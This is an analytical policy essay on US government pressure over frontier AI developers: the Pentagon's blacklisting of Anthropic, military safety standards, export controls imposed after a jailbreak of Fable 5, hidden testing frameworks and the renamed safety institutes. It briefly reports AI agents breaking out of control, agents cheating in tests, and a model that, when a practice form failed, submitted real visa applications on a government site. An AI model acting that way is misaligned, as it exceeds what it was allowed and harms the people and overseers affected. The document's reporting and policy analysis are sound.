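CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions. Anthropic had an interest in giving a high estimate, and the government no longer defends the ban on commercial dealings, but some of the cost was real. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Investors evidently thought Anthropic could bear the cost, since its shares closed their first day at $97.17, above the offer price of $83. A smaller developer with more of its revenue in defence might not survive a similar blacklisting.

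In October, 17 former senior national-security officials warned the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep a commitment to safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The officials came from both Republican and Democratic administrations.

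The effect would depend on how developers responded. The easiest response is to build a separate government version that refuses fewer requests, roughly as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The public version's safeguards could then stay the same. This approach works less well for contractors who use the commercial version to write code or proposals, because their work for the Pentagon depends on the same model that everyone else uses.

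A developer could also keep its limits but stop talking about them. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic mainly for speaking in public, and 38 employees of major AI companies told her that the measures would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. If other companies stay quiet to avoid similar punishment, outsiders will learn less about what developers consider unsafe, even if the models themselves don't change. This would be very hard to detect, because nobody can count the warnings that companies withhold.

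### Whether other developers changed their terms

Several developers had loosened their military policies before the Pentagon threatened any developer. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. It later worked with the defence company Anduril on defences against drones.

Meta's terms for Llama, its freely available model, prohibited military use until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for US national-security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version of Llama. Meta argued that it was in America's interest for its open models to succeed over China's. Because Meta was giving Llama away, the exception brought in little direct revenue,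 so commercial competition explains this decision less well than most others like it. But Meta had another motive, because it needed the US government's goodwill to keep releasing open models.

In February 2025, Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the pledge in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Two senior executives announcing the change cited a global competition between states for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead. Google also had a commercial reason for the change, as it was one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

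All three changes came at least a year before the designation, so it cannot have caused them. They suggest that national-security framing and the money available from defence customers were already moving policies in the direction Hegseth later demanded. Anthropic had also moved in that direction when it relaxed its terms for government users.

Hours after the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, and that existing law and policy already reflected these principles. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

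If Altman described the deal correctly, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sounded much like those it had rejected from Anthropic. The difference may be who controls them. A contract limit that restates current law no longer holds once the law or the Pentagon's policy changes, whereas Anthropic's limits would have stayed in place. OpenAI published principles for its national-security work in July 2026, but the contracts matter more because they determine what the Pentagon may do.

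None of these cases shows a developer weakening its safeguards because it feared a designation. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Their employers gained from the dispute, as rival suppliers moved to fill the gap Anthropic left, according to Mondaq. A company that wins business this way has a commercial reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, whether or not it fears punishment.

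### Whether military use lowers the standard for safety

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, base a wider argument in *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025) on risk thresholds, the levels of risk that a society will tolerate. Engineers developed such thresholds for nuclear systems during the Cold War and later applied similar methods to other dangerous machinery. There are no comparable agreed thresholds for AI.

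Khlaaf and West argue that developers and some AI safety organisations have filled this gap with loosely defined ideas of their own, a practice they call "safety revisionism". Talk of an arms race then makes delay seem more dangerous than an unreliable system. As a result, armed forces adopt general-purpose models on security grounds even though the models fall short of the standards they require of other equipment, and this makes the country less secure.

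The Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, gives a sense of what it normally requires. Engineers grade each hazard by its severity and probability. Any hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic". In the standard's example figures, the risk from such a hazard is:

- high if its probability is one in a thousand or more;
- serious if it is between one in a million and one in a thousand;
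- medium if it is below one in a million.

Showing that a failure is this rare takes a great deal of testing. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, which requires about 3/*p* trials without a failure. That is about 3,000 trials for a rate of one in a thousand, and 3 million for one in a million. Testers would also have to start again with each new model, because a new version of Claude completely replaces the old one.

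For software, the standard relies less on the probability of failure, because it is hard to estimate. The amount of checking depends instead on how severe a failure would be and how much control the software has. Software that could kill people before anyone can intervene needs the most checking, including analysis of its code. A language model that directed weapons by itself would fall into this category, but one of the main checks would be unavailable because nobody can yet read a model's weights as an engineer reads code.

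By this standard, Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons looks like ordinary safety engineering. But the standard also supports the Pentagon's position on who should decide, because it allows high risks if a sufficiently senior official formally accepts them. That official needs evidence about how the system fails, which the developer may be best placed to provide, but the government makes the decision.

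The standard also ranks designing out a hazard above adding built-in safety features, and ranks those features above warnings and written procedures. A trained refusal resembles a built-in feature, and a usage policy resembles a written procedure. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning treats the power to build in restrictions as a risk, which gives developers a reason to prefer usage policies, the weaker protection. But a built-in refusal can also be a hazard, for example if it stops an air-defence system from responding to an attack.

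Hegseth's January memorandum supports Khlaaf and West's argument. In it, he wrote that the Pentagon must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. He presented this choice of speed over assurance as a condition of military strength. The Pentagon had put Claude through demanding security certification, but that mainly tests how well a system protects information and does not show that a model can tell a soldier from a civilian.

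Their argument has several weak points. It is mostly about incentives and language, and they do not measure what the Pentagon required of comparable systems before and after it adopted general-purpose models. Many military uses, such as summarising documents, would never fall into the catastrophic category, so applying weapons standards to them would make little sense. A fair comparison would also include the people a model replaces or assists, who make fatal mistakes too.

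The Anthropic dispute also complicates their account of who lowers the threshold. They mainly blame developers and safety organisations, but here a developer argued for a stricter limit and a government department punished it for that. Anthropic had helped create the problem by selling the Pentagon a general-purpose model and supporting the idea of a contest with China. But once the military depended on that model, officials pressed harder for a lower standard than Anthropic did.

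## Government control over testing and release

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what a military customer could do with Claude. In June 2026, other parts of the US government began to influence which new models anyone could use. They started with an executive order asking developers to cooperate. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter threatening criminal penalties.

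### What the executive order covers

In May, President Trump put off signing a draft executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before wider release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026). The final version, Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, cut this to 30 days. WCBI's *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* quotes him as saying he delayed because the United States was "leading China" and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He never said which parts of the draft he disliked, but his explanation is fairly direct evidence that rivalry with China shortened a safety review.

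The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models", which it identifies only by their "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

The order tells several agencies to develop a classified set of tests, so nobody without a security clearance can know exactly where the threshold lies. It gives the final decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has only a consulting role. The NSA also has its own reasons to want models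 that are good at hacking, and had reportedly been using Mythos since April.

The order does not name a single agency to run the tests. In practice, much of the work seems to fall to CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST. The order also does not define the "access" that developers should give, which could mean ordinary use of the finished model, use of a version without safeguards, or access to the weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that participating companies may also face questions about their training data and the results of their own safety tests.

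The review period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the developer plans to give the model to its first "trusted partners", which may be well before a public launch. RUSI asks whether a proper review needs 30 days or whether that was just the period everyone could agree on. The draft had 90 days, which suggests that 30 was a compromise.

Developers and officials are also supposed to choose the trusted partners together. This gives the government some say over which companies get a new model first, and early access to a tool that finds software flaws is worth a lot to a bank or a security firm.

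Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. This gives developers only limited protection, because another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

### How Anthropic came to withdraw two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. The agencies had 60 days to write the voluntary framework, so the company did not yet have a threshold or procedure to follow. The US government had still helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

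Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch. The company also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

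Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got round these safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government saw this as a way to get Mythos-level abilities out of the public model.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, even one of Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

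Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter because it privately informs one company that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security notes that the department had often sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes using the letters to control AI models, and even access to those models, as unprecedented.

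Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, although the letter did not forbid Americans to use them. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The wider withdrawal was therefore Anthropic's decision, though the threat of prosecution left it little choice.

The restriction was an odd response to a jailbreak, because it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 to look for flaws but stopped a foreign engineer at Anthropic from using it to help fix the safeguards. A ban by nationality makes more sense if the main worry was foreign intelligence services.

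### The dispute over the flaw

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It found that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the letter was protecting an ability that Chinese users could already get from Kimi K2.7.

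The government has not published evidence to the contrary. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that was CAISI's job.

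According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency order issued over the original safeguards, but only Anthropic has described CAISI's opinion, and it had a strong incentive to quote the most favourable part.

The two sides also had no common way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

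- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

Amazon's technique would score low on the first question if other models really could do the same. Anthropic regards it as narrow, so it would probably score low on the second as well. It might score higher on the last two, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws. Officials who gave more weight to ease of use could reasonably have been more worried than Anthropic was.

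### Whether the letter was lawful

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the department had the power it used. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Fable 5 users send questions over the internet and get answers without ever seeing the weights or source code, and regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

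The department could reply that a foreign developer can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the rules do not treat ordinary compiled software as a release of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release either.

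The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia, yet it covered foreigners from every country. Officials in other departments might have raised such problems, but Kessler said that an is-informed letter did not need the interagency review that a licence application gets. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Because the department withdrew its controls a week later, the courts may never settle the legal question, and the government could impose similar controls again.

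### How access came back, and whether risk fell

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations in the United States, after deciding that its safeguards were now adequate. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. Trump's order, issued four weeks earlier, had stated that it created no approval requirement for developers.

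For those 18 days, the government decided when Anthropic could release its models and to whom. It also influenced which safeguards Anthropic built. During the talks, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, and accepted that the classifier would also interrupt more harmless coding work.

This probably did not reduce the risk by much. The new classifier mainly stops people from getting help from Fable 5 that they could get from weaker models. Meanwhile, the organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost access to it for two weeks, and foreign partners lost access for longer. Nobody has measured how many flaws went unrepaired as a result, so the net effect could even have been harmful.

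Anthropic's later promises may matter more. It says it will give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock, and set aside computing power for government tests. Some of this work began before June, and the company might have expanded it anyway. But a government team that can attack the safeguards before launch is more likely to find a serious weakness than one that reads about the safeguards afterwards.

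### What "voluntary" has meant

The White House finished its testing framework by the beginning of August and invited the main developers to discuss it. WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed the framework was finished but gave no details. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) noted that the White House had not explained how companies would submit their models, how officials would test them or what would happen after a bad result.

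CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive". But the government does not have to release its findings, and developers do not have to say whether they took part, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked for any changes to Astra or whether another company stayed out.

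A developer can legally decline, but according to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that companies had learned his bureau could restrict a model's distribution if its developer ignored the process in the June order. The letter to Anthropic made this threat credible.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 shows how the government can put pressure on developers. The company limited the launch to approved partners on 26 June at the White House's request, while Fable 5 was still off the market. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", CNA reported. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful with the model, but it probably would not have delayed a product launch and complained about it publicly if it had felt free to refuse.

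The Congressional Research Service sees a risk of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the dangers. The threat of export controls has probably kept refusals low so far, but it cannot do much about reviews that are too short. It also gives companies a reason to please officials that has little to do with how safe their models are.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

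By September, a series of break-outs by AI agents had made the government's approach look inadequate. The White House Accord of 29 September supports outside auditors and protective measures against cyber, biological and chemical threats and against unintended behaviour by the models. It is broader than the June order, which dealt only with hacking. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

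He also created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that advises on AI policy. Its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and its vice chair is Emil Michael of the Pentagon, who wrote the memorandum that supported Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, is also a member. But the group's two leaders come from intelligence and defence, which gives security agencies a say they did not have before. By the test in the opening section, this is good evidence of securitisation by routine.

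Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports the Force's warning to developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". In October, Anthropic had disclosed that a model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website in May and August. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the Force later told developers to disclose such incidents immediately and put Michael in charge of designing the process.

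It is unclear which law would make them do so. The incident-handling practices that NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published in October are voluntary. Michael said on 4 November that the Force would set out the laws that apply to AI companies within a week or two. He wanted to give the public confidence in the companies, and warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a rule that could "kill the industry", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

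At its 12 November meeting, the Force urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News. Officials worried that the threat of penalties was discouraging companies from sharing what they knew. A month earlier, the Force had been threatening consequences for those who failed to report.

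Accounts of the meeting differ on who would benefit. Bloomberg's source spoke of encouraging AI companies to report serious incidents. CNA describes a plan to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, come forward without fear. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* also discusses companies that suffer attacks because AI has overwhelmed their defences.

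This difference matters a great deal for safety. A hospital that reports a break-in is a victim, and leniency towards it does little harm if its defences were reasonable. Leniency towards the developer whose agent broke in is riskier, because the fear of paying for the damage is one of the developer's main financial reasons to contain the agent. That fear is already weak. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, although experts doubt that American law covers agents acting on their own. If the government relies on lawsuits instead of rules and also limits liability, little will deter a careless developer.

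Federal agencies can hold back their own enforcement but not a state's. California's suit against OpenAI could go ahead, and California law would still require large developers to report serious incidents to the state.

Anthropic is also supposed to report its models' failures through a process designed by Michael, the official who argued that the company was a danger to national security. A developer in that position might well report them, as Anthropic did with the visa forms, but its lawyers would review every sentence first.

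### Why a government might need this power

The basic argument for state review doesn't depend on whether the June letter was right. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If a company releases such a model with weak safeguards, most of the damage falls on people who aren't its customers. The company also earns nothing from the model until it is released, so its incentives make it a poor judge of when the model is ready.

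Some secrecy is also defensible. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which systems the NSA considers vulnerable. An intelligence agency also knows things about foreign hackers that a company does not. A regulator may have to act within hours, because someone who found a jailbreak that unlocked all of a model's hacking abilities could do a great deal of harm before an ordinary rule-making process produced a first draft.

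These arguments justify keeping the test questions secret and having an emergency power, but not keeping the framework itself secret or withholding the reasons for an emergency order even from the company that has to obey it. Members of both parties raised similar complaints at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

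Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and has drafted a bill that would allow this. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably, and soon, cause more than $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

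Amazon's report would almost certainly not have met that standard. The standard may be too high, though, because evidence that a particular release will soon cause a billion dollars of damage is likely to become available after the release. Anthropic also has an interest in making its products hard to stop.

### The European alternative

Published law gives the European Commission the power to test general-purpose AI models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a model's developer. Article 92 lets it test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that material does not show whether the developer is complying with the law or if the Commission suspects a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can ask for access through the model's normal interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

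Each demand must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Act also publishes a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations. If a model's training used more than that, the Act presumes that its capabilities could create such EU-wide risks, and the developer has extra duties to test it and limit the dangers. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

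| | US executive order | Letter of 12 June | EU AI Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Director of the NSA | Commerce Secretary | European Commission | Commerce Department and a federal judge |
| Which models | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | General-purpose models, with more duties above a published threshold | Those of the largest developers |
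| Must the developer cooperate? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power over release | None | Licence for any foreign user | Can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | Can stop a release that threatens mass harm |

The European system is easier to challenge, but not necessarily better at catching dangerous models. The Act does not give the Commission routine access to models before launch, and the amount of computation used in training is a crude guide to what a model can do. The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026. American agencies, by contrast, had helped to test Fable 5 before its release and could get it off the market in an evening.

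### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

RUSI's analysis describes the June events as the securitisation of access to frontier models. It objects that a few people are deciding who may use these models, on terms the public cannot see, though it does not dispute that the models deserve attention from security agencies. It predicts three consequences.

The first is fragmentation. Companies and governments each set their own levels of access without shared criteria, so independent testers cannot tell what access they are entitled to. Over the summer, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated separate lists of approved users at the same time, under different procedures. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that lawmakers attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc". Coordination has since increased somewhat, with a single testing framework, joint work on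 a scale for jailbreaks and plans for national reporting standards. The framework may have brought the companies' terms closer together, but because it is confidential, it may not have helped independent testers.

RUSI also predicted that countries other than the United States would be shut out, and would respond by building their own models or turning to open Chinese ones. They were shut out. When Mythos 5 came back in June, American organisations regained access, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the controls ended. For Fable 5, however, the exclusion lasted less than three weeks and affected Americans just as much.

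The evidence for the longer-term response is weaker. A group of British companies announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the European Commission proposed measures on technological independence. But RUSI cited both in June, only days after the letter, and projects of that size take longer than that to prepare. Chinese open models were also popular well before the letter. The withdrawal gave foreign governments a good argument for independence, but it is too early to say that it changed what they bought or built.

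RUSI uses "capture" to mean that governments can shape what a company offers because each company has to bargain alone. This prediction has held up best. Anthropic promised staff, computing power and early access while the government was keeping Anthropic's newest product off the market, and OpenAI limited a launch though it would have preferred a full one. According to Tucker, technology companies were also pitching ideas in August to keep their federal contracts.

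But the companies also challenge the government's controls and help shape them. Anthropic is lobbying for a law that would prevent every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and OpenAI criticised the government's choice of customers while complying with it. Developers are helping to write the scale by which officials may judge jailbreaks of their models, and Michael is working out the reporting rules with the companies that will have to report. This arrangement is so private that outsiders would have trouble telling whether it served the government's interests or the companies'.

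## Secrecy and the shift from safety to security in government institutes

The British and American governments both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. Both have since removed "safety" from the institutes' names. The British institute stopped working on bias but still studies loss of control. The American one still tests models, but officials have restricted what it publishes, so the public increasingly relies on developers to disclose what the government found.

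### What changed in Britain

When the British government launched its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four subjects for testing: deliberate misuse, such as getting help with weapons or cybercrime; harm to society, including biased outputs, manipulation and loss of privacy; weaknesses in the AI systems themselves; and loss of human control over them.

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as priorities, and ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

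The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objects that the new mandate covers only harms with a clear perpetrator. A model running a power grid could malfunction without anyone intending harm. The article compares the new approach to worrying about an airliner's pilot while ignoring the aircraft.

The institute's later work partly answers this objection. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests whether a model could copy itself to other computers, for example by obtaining money and computing power. In July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. It also continued some research on society, including a study of political persuasion with nearly 77,000 participants. The institute therefore kept working on loss of control after it was renamed, and bias was the main subject it dropped. But none of this work would establish whether a model is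 reliable enough to run a water system, so the objection still partly holds.

### What changed in the United States

The American institute is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Its founders gave it a remit covering national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but promised in the same statement to keep AI secure by national-security standards.

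The second renaming came in autumn 2026, after the president ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one. The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are also nearly the same as those Lutnick announced in 2025.

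| | UK, 2023 | UK, since February 2025 | US, 2023–24 | US, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Main focus | Included | Main focus |
| Loss of control | Named as a subject for testing | Research continues | Named in Biden's 2023 order | Not named |
| Bias | Named as a subject for testing | Ruled out | Part of individual rights | Not named |
| Rival countries' models | Not named | Not named | Not named | Added |
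| Resisting foreign regulation | Not named | Not named | Not named | Added |

The American institute's work on frontier models focused on national security well before Lutnick renamed it. In November 2024 it set up a task force with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and other agencies to test models for national-security risks. Its joint tests with the British institute that year covered biology, hacking and software development, but not bias. FedScoop reasonably judged that the American institute's main role in 2025 was "more or less the same".

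The larger change was in which models CAISI wrote about. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives. This was a test for political bias, so CAISI had not entirely dropped that subject when evaluating Chinese models.

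At a conference in October 2024, researchers in a NIST exercise on social harm found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, such as by giving out false information or private data. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) reports that NIST finished its report on the exercise near the end of Biden's term but never published it. Companies therefore lost a chance to learn about weaknesses in NIST's guidance to them that the exercise had exposed.

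CAISSI's mandate limits its national-security evaluations to "demonstrable risks", such as those from hacking, biology and chemical weapons. In 2025 an official could have used that phrase to exclude loss of control as speculative, but that would be difficult after the break-outs of 2026. CAISSI now works on accidents again, though it mostly treats them as security incidents. It has published research on agents that cheat in tests, and its October guidance on handling incidents covers the training and evaluation of models.

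### Fewer reports and closer supervision

In June 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out Trump's order on testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report, also reports that the White House had already made CAISI take down an announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. A national-security memorandum published that month left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had made the institute the government's main contact with developers.

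The halt was not complete, since CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July. The testers rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as level with that of an Anthropic model released about four months earlier. An administration that wanted only to advertise American dominance would have had little reason to publish that.

The loss of reports on American models is more serious. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported that publicly known jailbreaks got round its safeguards in most cases. By contrast, the public has only Anthropic's account of what CAISI thought of Fable 5's safeguards.

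On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, where Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, would supervise them. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House neither confirmed nor denied the arrangement and did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. It replied that Trump had established the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers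 for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. A White House official's earlier account makes the story more credible.

Later in November, the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. If CAISSI's reporting line stays the same, one of its two supervisors will have come straight from the Pentagon.

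Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. CAISI never had much legal protection against this, because it belongs to a department whose head the president can dismiss. It had some political independence and a practice of publishing, but that independence was already shrinking in April, when the White House removed a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

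Being closer to the president could also help CAISSI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the agency's staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June restrictions, but that their results had little influence on the decision. The British institute shows that a testing body can be close to the government's leadership and still publish its findings. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and a former official of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became its interim director. CAISSI's independence would be more credible if it published an unwelcome finding about an American model.

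### How secrecy reaches developers' decisions

A developer's claim that a model is safe is useful to other people only if someone they trust can check it. Secrecy changes who can check it, and so affects which safeguards a developer builds and what it discloses.

#### Classified test results

CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, and other agencies handle the classified ones. The case for this division is strongest for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret as soon as anyone produces it, including a private company. A developer would run serious legal risks by writing its own detailed test of whether a model could help design a bomb, and few of its staff could judge whether the answers were correct.

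Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons. From April 2024, NNSA specialists questioned Claude in a top-secret environment to see what it would reveal. They could not share everything they learned, but they could give Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one, such as a student's question about reactors. The list's level of secrecy was low enough for Anthropic's engineers to use it.

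The engineers turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts, so the NNSA did not have to read customers' messages. According to Anthropic's August 2025 account, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. The company then began using it on some of Claude's traffic. Real use produced false alarms, for instance when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second check, which looked at related conversations together, helped to identify these false alarms.

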